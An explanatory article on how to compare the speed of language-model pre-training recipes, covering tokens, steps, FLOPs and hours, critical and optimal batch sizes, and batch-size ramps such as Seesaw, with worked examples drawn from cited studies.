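# Comparing the speed of language-model pre-training recipes: tokens, steps, compute and hours

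## What a training run spends and what "faster" can mean

Pre-training is the stage in which a large language model starts from random numbers and learns to predict text, before developers tune it to follow instructions or hold a conversation. It usually accounts for most of the cost. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that pre-training made up over 95% of the cost of DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model.

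A pre-training recipe is the full set of choices developers make when training a language model, such as the rule for updating the model, the amount of text per update, the data and the number format. It does not include the amount of hardware. Researchers who propose a new recipe tend to sum up its advantage in a single multiple, such as "2x faster". This is a ratio between two training runs, and the same two runs can give quite different ratios depending on whether one counts text, updates, arithmetic or hours.

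### Inside a training run

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. At each position in a text, it gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. Lower is better. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token (e⁻³, strictly a geometric mean). If one recipe's loss is 0.05 nats lower than another's, its model typically gives the correct token about 1.05 times as much probability.

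Training repeats one loop. The computer takes a batch of text, measures the loss on it, works out which direction to move each parameter to lower that loss (the gradient), and adjusts all the parameters slightly. One round of this is a step, and the batch size is the number of tokens in the batch. *The Life of a Token* (2026) puts the batch size of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 at about 3.2 million tokens, enough for roughly 26 copies of the *Divine Comedy*.

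The learning rate sets the size of the nudge, and the learning-rate schedule sets how that rate changes during the run. Most runs raise it from zero over a short warmup and lower it again by the end. A cosine schedule lowers the rate along half a cosine wave over the whole run. A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end, typically over the last 10–20% of the steps according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) explains that a cosine schedule needs a run length fixed in advance, whereas developers can start the decay phase of WSD whenever they decide to finish.

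The optimizer is the formula that turns gradients into updates. AdamW, long the standard choice and still the usual baseline, scales each parameter's update separately, using running averages of that parameter's past gradients. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole and evens out its update so that a few strong directions do not dominate.

### What a run spends

Four identities connect the quantities that a paper might count:

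- tokens = batch size × steps
- FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
- wall-clock time = steps × seconds per step
- device-hours = devices × hours

FLOPs here means the number of arithmetic operations. The factor of 6 comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Running the model forward on one token takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to get the gradients takes about twice as many, another 4. The rule is for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, and it leaves out some arithmetic, such as the part that grows with the length of the text in view. *Search From the Start* (2026) lists 4.51 × 10²⁰ FLOPs for training a model of 1.4 billion parameters on 44.0 billion tokens, roughly a fifth more than the rule gives. An error like that cancels when both runs train the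 same model, but it may not when the architectures differ.

A token count can include every token a run processes or only those that come from documents. In the same experiment, the new method and the standard one each processed 44.0 billion tokens in 41,936 steps, but only 28.2 billion of the new method's tokens came from documents, so it used about a third less text.

The split of wall-clock time into steps and seconds per step follows *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (Shallue, Lee and colleagues, 2018). The split is useful because the number of steps carries over from one machine to another, while the seconds per step depend on the hardware. Device-hours (GPU-hours if the chips are GPUs) track the bill most closely, because renting twice as many chips for half as long costs about the same.

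*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in 50,863 steps, or about 2 million tokens per step. Each step took about 0.70 seconds on 80 GPUs, so the run lasted 9.9 hours and used 790 GPU-hours. By the rule of 6, it required about 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens in 10,000 steps, which required about 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. This second run did well under half the arithmetic but used more GPU-hours, 1,136 in total, because it took 71 hours on 16 GPUs of an older generation. Device-hours are therefore a fair way to compare the compute used by two runs only when both use the same hardware.

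### How loss depends on size and data

Researchers commonly describe the loss at the end of training with a formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to a set of finished runs (B is not the batch size). E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The N term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the D term is the loss added by limited training. The fitted exponents are well below one, and each doubling of the training text lowers the loss by less than the previous doubling. Late in a run, a small improvement in loss can therefore be equivalent to training on a great deal more text.

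With a fixed number of FLOPs, a larger model has to be trained on fewer tokens, so there is a best balance between model size and training length. Hoffmann's group estimated from over 400 training runs that this balance is about 20 tokens per parameter, for example 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters. They tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Papers now express the length of a run as a multiple of this ratio, called the Chinchilla ratio, so "8x Chinchilla" means about 160 tokens per parameter.

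Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for reaching a given loss with the fewest training FLOPs. Developers often go far past it because a small model trained for longer takes less compute to run afterwards, as Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Power Lines*. Experiments in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) range from 5 to 2,560 tokens per parameter, or from a quarter of Chinchilla's ratio to 128 times it. A speed-up measured at one end of that range may not hold at the other.

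### Equal loss and equal budget

An equal-loss comparison measures how many tokens, FLOPs or hours each recipe needs to reach the same target loss, while an equal-budget comparison measures the loss each recipe reaches with a fixed amount of one of these resources.

Both can describe the same experiment. The paper *Muon* (2025) compares the optimizer of that name with AdamW and gives the result each way. At equal loss, Muon needed 48–52% of AdamW's FLOPs. At equal compute, its final loss was 2–4% lower. So "twice as fast" and "3% better" are here one and the same finding. (Whether the factor of two would survive a better-tuned AdamW is a separate matter.)

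Only the equal-loss comparison gives a multiple directly. It measures how much of the same resource each recipe needed, and dividing the baseline's amount by the new recipe's gives the multiple. An equal-budget comparison produces two losses, and their ratio does not measure speed. Suppose the new recipe ends at 2.80 nats and the baseline at 2.85. Converting that gap into a multiple requires knowing how much longer the baseline would have to train to reach 2.80, which depends on how steeply its loss is still falling. It could need a few per cent more training or 50% more. Wen and colleagues solve this by fitting a curve to AdamW's final losses at several training lengths and using it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer. The multiple then depends on the fitted curve as well as on the runs.

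Plotting the loss of both runs over time does not settle which is faster either. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, call the direct comparison of two training curves "ill-posed". Real curves are noisy and often cross several times, and even when one stays below the other throughout, it is unclear how much better it is. They instead fix a target error beforehand and time how long each method takes to reach it. Their benchmark, AlgoPerf, still works this way. In the version that *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes, the language-modelling task has a target equivalent to about 3.10 nats and a basic time limit of just under nine hours. Dahl and colleagues concede that any target is somewhat arbitrary. A different target could change the measured speedup, or even which method is faster.

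The equal-loss comparison gives two ratios. The token ratio is the number of tokens the baseline needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the new recipe needs. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) uses it to compare Muon with AdamW. The compute multiplier is the same fraction with FLOPs in place of tokens. By the rule of 6, the two ratios are equal if both recipes train the same model, except for any extra arithmetic the optimizer needs. Wen and colleagues put that extra at under 10% per step for well-implemented optimizers of Muon's kind, so they mainly count tokens.

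### One pair of runs, counted several ways

In an invented example, two runs train a 5-billion-parameter model to the same final loss. Run A uses batches of 1 million tokens for 100,000 steps on 64 chips. Run B uses batches of 2 million tokens for 50,000 steps on 128 chips. Each step takes 1.8 seconds in both runs.

| | Run A | Run B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100,000 | 50,000 | 2 |
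| Tokens | 100 billion | 100 billion | 1 |
| FLOPs | 3 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| Wall-clock time | 50 hours | 25 hours | 2 |
| Device-hours | 3,200 | 3,200 | 1 |

Run B is "2x faster" in steps and in hours. It saves no text, no arithmetic and, at a fixed price per chip-hour, no money. The time saving came from the extra 64 chips, and the larger batch only made it possible to use them. On the original 64 chips, Run B would still take half as many steps, but each step would contain twice the work and take about twice as long, so the run would last 50 hours again.

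The example assumes that doubling the batch leaves the final loss unchanged for the same number of tokens, and that the time per step stays constant. The first assumption is roughly true of small batches, but beyond the critical batch size, larger batches need clearly more tokens to reach the same loss. As for the second, each chip handles 15,625 tokens per step in both runs and so does the same amount of work on them, but 128 chips have more results to exchange than 64, which could lengthen the step. Shallue and colleagues found this assumption realistic on Google's TPU pods, large clusters of linked chips, where the time per step stayed almost constant over a range of batch sizes.

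A recipe can be faster when measured in hours but slower when measured in tokens. Shallue and colleagues note that a larger batch can shorten training while using more data in total, provided the number of steps falls.

A new method can also reduce steps by a larger percentage than hours if it makes each step slower. *CAST* (2026) introduces a way of limiting the size of updates. The method reached the final loss of the best of nine baselines at step 4,639 of 5,000, which is 7.2% fewer steps. But each step took 1.9% longer than with a simpler limiting method, so the estimated reduction in time was 5.5%.

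### Percentages and multiples

Some papers give the share of a resource saved and others a multiple. To convert a saving into a multiple, divide 1 by the share that is left:

$$\text{multiple} = \frac{1}{1 - \text{saving}}$$

A 20% saving is a 1.25x speedup, 50% is 2x, 67% is about 3x and 90% is 10x. The speedup grows faster as the saving increases, so going from 50% to 60% adds more to it than going from 0% to 30%.

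*Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) reports about 36% less wall-clock time at equal FLOPs for a schedule that raises the batch size during training. The theoretical limit is a saving of 1 − 2/π, or 36.3%, which is a speedup of π/2, or 1.57x. *SOAP* (2024) introduces another optimizer that works on whole matrices. With batches of 2 million tokens, it reports at least 40% fewer steps than AdamW (1.67x) and at least 35% less wall-clock time (1.54x). A saving of 36% or 40% looks more modest than it is next to a headline of "2x", which is a saving of 50%.

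Papers also report how much more the baseline needs. If AdamW needs 50% more tokens than a new optimizer, the token ratio is 1.5x and the saving is 33%. The phrase "50% faster" is more ambiguous. It can mean half the time (2x) or 1.5 times the speed, and readers can tell which only from the underlying hours.

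## How batch size exchanges tokens for steps

The comparison of Runs A and B assumed that doubling the batch size does not increase the number of tokens needed. Gradient noise explains why this is nearly true for small batches but not for large ones.

### Gradient noise

Ideally, each update would use the gradient of the loss over all the text the model might be given. Computing that at every step is infeasible, so training estimates it from a single batch. A batch of different documents would give a somewhat different estimate. The random error in these estimates is called gradient noise, and it shrinks as the batch grows, much as a poll becomes more accurate with more respondents. If the examples are independent, doubling the batch halves the variance of the estimate.

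McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, built a theory of batch size on the fact that each batch gives a noisy estimate of the true gradient. With a tiny batch, the estimate is mostly noise and a single update achieves little. Two such updates in a row make about as much progress as one update computed from both batches together, so merging the batches saves a step without using more tokens. With a huge batch, the estimate is already close to the true gradient, so merging two batches doubles the computation per update and leaves the update almost unchanged.

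The formal version starts from the expected drop in loss after one step of size ε:

$$\text{drop} = \varepsilon |G|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\left(G^{T}HG + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right)$$

G is the true gradient, H describes how the loss surface curves, Σ describes how much the gradients of single examples vary, and B is the batch size. The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the loss from overshooting, and noise makes it worse, especially when B is small. Small batches therefore call for small steps. If ε takes its best value for each batch size, the formula becomes

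$$\text{best drop} = \frac{\text{maximum drop}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^{T}HG}$$

When the batch size is far below the gradient noise scale, B_noise, the progress per step is proportional to the batch size. A batch equal to B_noise gives half the maximum progress per step, so any larger batch gives less than twice that progress.

### The 2018 law

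Suppose for a moment that the noise scale stayed constant during a run. The number of steps needed to reach a target loss would then be a minimum, Smin, multiplied by (1 + B_noise/B). Multiplying the steps by the batch size gives the tokens. McCandlish and colleagues average over a noise scale that changes during training and arrive at the same kind of curve:

$$\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1$$

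Here E is the number of tokens needed to reach the target (not the irreducible loss, for which Hoffmann's formula uses the same letter) and S is the number of steps. Emin is the smallest possible number of tokens, which very small batches approach. Smin is the smallest possible number of steps, which very large batches approach. The critical batch size is Emin/Smin. Since tokens equal batch size times steps, the law can also take a form that is easier to use:

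$$E = E_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right), \qquad S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right)$$

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps.

If Emin is 20 billion tokens and the critical batch size is 1 million tokens at a given target loss, then Smin is 20,000 steps.

| Batch size | Tokens to reach the target | Steps to reach the target |
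|---|---|---|
| 0.25 million | 25 billion | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 40 billion | 40,000 |
| 4 million | 100 billion | 25,000 |

The runs in the first and last rows use the same recipe, except that the last run's batch is 16 times as large. The last run takes a quarter as many steps but uses 4 times as many tokens, so it is better by steps and worse by tokens.

As the batch grows, each doubling saves a smaller share of the steps and requires a larger percentage increase in tokens. Going from 62,500 to 125,000 tokens per batch cuts the steps by 47% and adds 6% to the tokens. Going from 4 million to 8 million cuts the steps by only 10% and adds 80% to the tokens. The second doubling might still be worthwhile for a developer with idle chips and a deadline.

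In a recent language model, increasing the batch size over a wide range can reduce the number of steps with almost no change in the final loss, for the same number of training tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a model on 10.4 billion tokens at batch sizes from 256,000 to 2 million tokens, choosing the best learning rate at each. The final losses for batch sizes up to 1 million were within 0.001 of each other, and the loss at 2 million, which took one-eighth as many steps as 256,000, was within 0.004.

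The derivation of the law is loose, and McCandlish and colleagues acknowledge its "many unfounded assumptions". It covers only a single training step, treats the loss surface as quadratic, and assumes the best possible step size and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights directly along the batch gradient. They therefore relied on experiments. On image, game and language tasks, they trained at a wide range of batch sizes, searched for the best learning rate at each one, and found that the curve fitted well in most cases. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images for a simple image model to at least 10 million observations for a system that played the video game Dota 2. It also rose during training, typically by a factor of ten or more, because the gradient shrinks as the model improves while the noise does not, so each critical batch size applies to a particular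 target loss. The only language model in these tests was a single-layer network of an older type, so whether the law fits modern models had to be tested in later work.

### Measuring the critical batch size

Estimating the noise scale takes little extra compute and only one training run. This made it an attractive substitute for measuring the critical batch size directly, which requires training to the same loss at many batch sizes.

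Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, did this for models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They define the critical batch size as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more tokens than a small, efficient one. This limit is stricter than the 2018 law's, which is 100% more than the minimum. In the worked example, token use is 20% above Emin at a batch of 0.2 million tokens and 100% above it at 1 million. Two papers can therefore describe the same curve but report critical batch sizes that differ by a factor of about five.

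It is hard to measure directly how many steps a given batch size needs to reach the target, because most learning-rate schedules require the number of steps to be set in advance. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the learning rate constant and evaluating a running average of the weights, which has much the same effect as lowering the rate at the end. They also tuned the learning rate and momentum (the averaging of recent gradients).

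The critical batch size grew as the 0.47 power of the number of parameters when larger models were trained on proportionally more text, as the Chinchilla ratio prescribes. The fit gives about 0.5 million tokens for a model of 151 million parameters and about 1.3 million for one of 1.2 billion. Either the larger model or the longer training could have caused that growth, so further experiments varied the two separately. With the data fixed at about 3 billion tokens, the exponent fell to 0.087, and an eightfold increase in parameters raised the critical batch size by only about 20%. With the model fixed at 302 million parameters, longer training raised it about as much as increasing both had, so nearly all of the growth came from the additional data.

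Bergsma and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different method. For each batch size, they trained models on several amounts of text, fitted a curve to the final losses, and used the curve to estimate how many tokens that batch size would need to reach the target loss. This let them use an ordinary schedule that lowers the learning rate to zero. They found that the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the number of tokens, so four times as much text allows batches about twice as large for the same percentage of extra tokens. Their fitted exponent of 0.46 almost matches the 0.47 that Zhang and colleagues obtained with another dataset, architecture and schedule, which makes this one of the firmer findings in the area.

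A smaller model trained for longer can be easier to speed up with extra chips. Bergsma and colleagues found that models of 266 million parameters trained on 80 tokens per parameter beat models of 610 million trained on 20, on both compute and estimated time, when both used large batches.

Full runs at many batch sizes take a lot of compute and give only one average figure for the whole of training. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) used less compute to track how the critical batch size changes during training. They took saved checkpoints of the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. From each checkpoint they trained several short branches with different batch sizes for 2 billion tokens each, raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. The critical batch size was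 the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at every smaller size they tried.

The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The curves for the two model sizes looked alike, which fits the finding that model size matters little. Merrill and colleagues also estimated the gradient noise scale on the same models. It was several orders of magnitude below the measured values, and for the 7-billion-parameter model it did not follow the same trend. They point out that using the noise scale assumes that the optimizer is plain SGD, although language models usually train with Adam-type optimizers, and that the loss surface curves equally in all directions. The noise scale still explains why increasing the batch size eventually stops helping, but it looks unreliable for setting the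 batch size of a modern run.

The branching figure of 17 million tokens per batch may be too low or too high. It may be too low because the 2-billion-token window is only about 120 steps at that batch size, and the method assumes that a branch which has caught up by then will not fall behind later. It may be too high because the tolerance of 0.01 nats, which is arbitrary, as Merrill and colleagues say, can correspond to a lot of training late in a long run. Their 17 million and the 1.3 million from Zhang and colleagues can both be right, because the two papers define "critical" differently and the 17 million is a local value deep into a run of hundreds of billions of tokens, while the 1.3 million is an average over about 24 billion.

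### When a batch is too small

Under the 2018 law, the number of tokens needed keeps falling towards Emin as the batch shrinks, so a batch of one example needs the fewest. Experiments with AdamW usually don't show this pattern. Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model at the Chinchilla ratio with eight batch sizes, all on the same number of tokens. They tuned the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) for each batch size.

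| Batch size (sequences) | Final loss |
|---|---|
| 63 | 2.579 |
| 126 | 2.565 |
| 252 | 2.563 |
| 504 | 2.570 |
| 1,008 | 2.592 |
| 2,016 | 2.637 |
| 4,032 | 2.733 |
| 8,064 | 2.891 |

The optimal batch size, here 252 sequences, gives the lowest loss for a given model and number of tokens. The critical batch size instead marks how far above that optimum a developer can go before training needs many extra tokens. The table also shows that a batch four times too large raises the loss more than one four times too small, by 0.029 nats compared with 0.016. A batch 32 times too large raises it by 0.33 nats.

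Bergsma and colleagues found that the optimal batch size grows roughly as D^0.4, where D is the number of training tokens. Model size again made no clear difference. They still consider the 2018 law a decent description because losses differ so little among small batches, but it fits less well at the smallest batch sizes.

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, builds the optimum into the formula for the loss. Hoffmann's formula has one term for the amount of data. Schaipp splits it in two, one for the batch size B and one for the number of steps S:

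$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{P}{B^{\beta}} + \frac{Q}{S^{\gamma}}$$

N is the number of parameters and the other letters are fitted constants. With a fixed number of tokens, a larger batch shrinks the third term but enlarges the fourth, because the run has fewer steps. The best batch size minimizes the total. Schaipp fitted the formula to 246 results from about 3,000 public AdamW runs by Li and colleagues, keeping only the best learning rate for each setting. The fit gives an optimal batch size of about 0.67 × D^0.566 tokens, which is roughly 0.45 million tokens for a run of 20 billion tokens and 1.1 million for a run of 100 billion.

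Other fits also find that longer runs have larger optimal batches, but they disagree on how much larger. DeepSeek's 2024 formula, which Schaipp converts from compute to tokens, has an exponent of 0.688 and gives about 3.2 million tokens for the 100-billion-token run, nearly three times the previous estimate. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) lists published exponents from 0.33 to 0.82 and derives 0.5 from theory. The lowest of these, 0.3271, is also DeepSeek's exponent for compute, so the true spread for tokens may be narrower.

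The same theory suggests why the 2018 law doesn't predict an optimal batch size. Under the theory, plain SGD with the best step size has no optimum beyond the trivial one, as McCandlish and colleagues' formula implies. A nontrivial optimum appears for methods such as Muon, or a version of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. These methods' updates stay roughly the same size however noisy the gradient is.

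Schaipp's formula should be used with caution. Its fitted value for L₀ is close to zero, which would mean that a large enough model with enough training could predict text almost perfectly, and the fit changes noticeably on a second set of runs. The formula locates the optimal batch size better than it predicts the loss at other batch sizes, so Schaipp used a separate fit to estimate how much compute a suboptimal batch size wastes. The waste is at most 5% across a range of batch sizes around the optimum in which the largest is about four times the smallest.

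### Crossing loss curves

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) challenge the 2018 law more sharply in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*. They trained five models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters with AdamW at a constant learning rate, as in the long middle phase of a WSD schedule, using batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. When they plotted loss against tokens, the curves for different batch sizes crossed. Early in training, small batches gave lower loss for the same number of tokens, as the law predicts, but larger batches later reached the lower losses with fewer tokens.

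Zhou and colleagues replace the law with a curve in three parts:

$$E(S) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{c}{S - S_{\min}} + c_0 & \text{few steps, large batches} \\[2ex] C\,(S - S_{\text{opt}})^2 + E_{\min} & \text{around the optimum} \\[1ex] B_{\min}\,S + a_0 & \text{many steps, small batches} \end{cases}$$

The first part of the curve has the same shape as in the 2018 law, where the curve keeps falling towards Emin as the steps increase. Here it reaches its lowest point at the optimal batch size, Emin/Sopt, and then rises along a straight line. The slope of that line, Bmin, is the smallest batch size that can reach the target loss. As the batch size shrinks towards Bmin, the numbers of steps and tokens both grow without limit. Both Bmin and the optimal batch size rise as the target loss falls, which explains the crossing, because a batch that is large enough early in training can be too small later.

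The formula McCandlish and colleagues used for the drop in loss also implies a minimum batch size if the learning rate ε is fixed. As B shrinks, the noise term eventually outweighs the gain, and the loss stops falling. This never happens in their 2018 derivation, because ε shrinks along with the batch. Zhou and colleagues trained every batch size at the same learning rate, 6 × 10⁻⁴, which they list as a limitation. They attribute the failure of the law to the constant phase of the schedule. However, McCandlish and colleagues also trained mainly at constant learning rates, but chose a separate rate for each batch size. At least part of the crossing therefore probably reflects a learning rate that was too high for the small batches.

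Tuning the learning rate does not always remove the effect. von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that learn to repair corrupted text instead of predicting the next token. They searched for the best learning rate at each of seven batch sizes and still found a minimum batch size for each target loss. Their version of the law keeps the hyperbola but gives it a floor on both sides. Rearranged into a simpler form, it reads:

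$$\left(\frac{S_{\min}}{S}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{B_{\min}}{B}\right)^{\alpha} = 1$$

The batch size that used the fewest tokens grew as D^0.82, faster than in most studies of ordinary language models. The exponent may not apply to those models because the training objective differs, but the result shows that an optimal batch size can still exist after a search over learning rates.

Lowering the learning rate at the end of a run can change which batch size gives the lower loss. Merrill and colleagues also trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 608 billion tokens, with fixed batches of 1,024 and 4,096 documents. While the learning rate was still well above zero, the larger batch had the lower loss, 2.596 against 2.606. After they lowered the rate to zero over another 50 billion tokens, the smaller batch was ahead, at 2.549 against 2.551. A likely reason is that a high learning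 rate leaves more noise in the weights when batches are small, and the decay removes it. The final gap is tiny and comes from one run per batch size. Still, a reader who saw only the first pair of losses would have concluded that the smaller batch wasted tokens. In small-scale tests, von Rütte and colleagues found instead that the decay lowered the loss by about the same percentage at every batch size.

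*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the penalty for small batches comes from incomplete tuning. Adam-type optimizers keep a running average of squared gradients, and the setting β₂ controls how many steps it covers. Most researchers leave β₂ unchanged when they change the batch size. With a batch of 512 sequences and β₂ at 0.95, a gradient loses half its weight in the average after about 14 steps, or roughly 7,000 sequences. With a batch of one sequence and the same β₂, it loses half its weight after only about 14 sequences, and the average becomes very noisy. Raising β₂ to 0.9999 brings the figure back to about 7,000 sequences.

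With this correction, they trained stably at a batch size of one. When they searched over the learning rate and both averaging settings on a 30-million-parameter model, every optimizer they tried did best at the smallest batch size. They also repeated an earlier experiment that had shown a U-shaped curve of loss against batch size, and found that slower averaging made the small batches competitive. They checked their approach on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, but searched exhaustively only on the smallest. Von Rütte and colleagues, by contrast, saw little benefit from changing β₂.

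The evidence on small batches remains mixed. AdamW with its usual settings has an optimal batch size, which grows with the length of the run. It is unclear whether there would still be an optimum if every setting were tuned for each batch size, and the theory for SGD does not answer this for other optimizers. For large batches, all of these studies find that, past some point, further savings in steps require more and more tokens.

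### Choosing batch sizes for a comparison

The critical batch size depends on both the recipe and the data. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) found that it was much larger for Adam and K-FAC (an optimizer that estimates the curvature of the loss) than for plain SGD. A comparison at a single batch size can therefore favour one recipe simply because that size suits it better.

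An invented example shows how large the effect can be. The baseline follows the curve of the worked example, with an Emin of 20 billion tokens and a critical batch size of 1 million tokens. A new recipe has the same Emin but a critical batch size of 4 million tokens.

| Shared batch size | Baseline tokens | New recipe's tokens | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 million | 25 billion | 21.25 billion | 1.18x |
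| 1 million | 40 billion | 25 billion | 1.6x |
| 4 million | 100 billion | 40 billion | 2.5x |
| 16 million | 340 billion | 100 billion | 3.4x |

Every row compares the same two recipes at the same target loss. Because the recipes in a row share a batch size, the ratio of steps equals the ratio of tokens, so a single row doesn't show that the two ratios can differ. A paper that tested only batches of 4 million could report that one recipe needs 2.5x fewer tokens than the other. With small batches, however, both recipes approach 20 billion tokens and that advantage disappears.

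The new recipe's main advantage is that it tolerates larger batches. If each recipe may use 40 billion tokens, the baseline needs 40,000 steps, while the new recipe needs 10,000 because its batches are four times as large. A developer with enough chips to process the larger batches can therefore train in a quarter as many steps. If each recipe may instead take 40,000 steps, the baseline needs 40 billion tokens and the new recipe about 23 billion, a ratio of 1.75.

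Measured results show the same pattern. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) compares an optimizer called FOAM with AdamW on a small GPT-2 model. All runs used 2.49 billion tokens, with the learning rate tuned separately for each batch size. As the batch grew from 0.5 million to 1 million and then 2 million tokens, AdamW's final loss rose from 3.370 to 3.465 and then 3.956, while FOAM's rose from 3.309 to 3.315 and then 3.364. The gap between them was 0.06 nats at the smallest batch and 0.59 at the largest, where AdamW was plainly far beyond its useful range. The results for the two larger batches come from single runs, but a tenfold change in the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

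The paper also reports that larger batches cut FOAM's time to reach AdamW's best loss from 24.9 minutes to 8.2. This assumes that the number of chips grows with the batch, so the faster run uses four times as many chips and about a third more device-minutes than the slower one.

A fair comparison should therefore tune the batch size separately for each recipe, and the best batch size depends on the resource being compared. If the claim is about tokens or compute, each recipe should use the batch size that reaches the target with the fewest tokens. If it is about time, each should use the batch size that reaches the target soonest on the same hardware, which will often be larger. To keep the comparison fair, settings that depend on batch size must be adjusted when it changes, including in the baseline. For Adam-type optimizers at a fixed number of tokens, the best learning rate rises roughly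 with the square root of the batch size, but Bergsma and colleagues found it more effective to keep the learning rate fixed and raise the weight decay in proportion to the batch size.

If Schaipp's estimate holds, trying batch sizes a factor of two apart should usually come within about 5% of the best result, which is accurate enough to test a claimed 2x speedup but not a 1.05x one. The best batch size increases with the number of tokens, so one that suited a short test needs rechecking before a longer run.

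Instead of picking one batch size, researchers can report a curve for each recipe, showing the tokens and steps it needs to reach the same loss at batch sizes from well below the critical one to well above it. If the new recipe needs fewer tokens than the baseline at every number of steps, it is better whether a developer cares about tokens or steps. If the curves cross, which recipe is faster depends on how many chips and how much text are available.

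## Schedules that raise the batch size during training

The critical batch size rises during training, so a constant batch size that suits the end of a run is too large at the start, and one that suits the start takes more steps than necessary later. A batch ramp starts with a small batch and increases its size during training. Developers of large models already use ramps, mostly set by hand. *LIBRA* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including those for Meta's Llama 3, which went from 4 million tokens per batch to 8 million and then 16 million, and MiniMax-01, which went from 16 million to 128 million.

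### How a ramp saves steps

A run on 100 billion tokens takes 100,000 steps with batches of 1 million tokens. Suppose the developer instead uses batches of 1 million tokens for the first 50 billion, 2 million for the next 25 billion and 4 million for the last 25 billion. The stages take 50,000, 12,500 and 6,250 steps, or 68,750 in total, which is 31% fewer for the same text and FLOPs. Nearly three quarters of the remaining steps are in the first stage, so an even larger batch at the end would save little more.

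The saving depends on which constant batch the ramp replaces. The same ramp takes 2.75 times as many steps as a constant batch of 4 million tokens, but it may reach a given loss with fewer tokens.

None of this arithmetic guarantees that the loss stays the same. That depends on what happens to the learning rate when the batch grows.

### Seesaw

Seesaw, a method from Meterez and colleagues, modifies a schedule that lowers the learning rate at a constant batch size. Wherever that schedule would halve the learning rate, Seesaw divides it by √2 and doubles the batch size. Both runs process the same tokens, but Seesaw takes half as many steps per token as the original schedule after the first change and a quarter as many after the second.

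The reasoning begins with plain SGD. Compare two steps at half the learning rate, each with a batch of B, with one full step on a batch of 2B. If the true gradient G barely changes between the two small steps, they move the weights by

$$\frac{\eta}{2}(G + \xi_1) + \frac{\eta}{2}(G + \xi_2) = \eta\left(G + \frac{\xi_1 + \xi_2}{2}\right)$$

where η is the full learning rate and ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the noise in the two batches. The right-hand side is one full step whose noise averages over 2B examples, which is what the large batch gives. For plain SGD, then, doubling the batch can stand in for halving the learning rate.

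Adam-type optimizers complicate this because they divide each update by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. Meterez and colleagues analyse normalized SGD, a simpler stand-in that divides the whole gradient by its root-mean-square size. They assume this size is mostly noise. The noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so doubling the batch makes the divisor √2 times smaller and the update √2 times larger. Dividing the learning rate by √2 cancels the increase.

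The Seesaw paper proves that, for noisy linear regression, the two schedules end with errors within a constant factor of each other. The proof doesn't show that the errors are equal, and it doesn't cover language models, so the case for Seesaw rests mainly on experiments.

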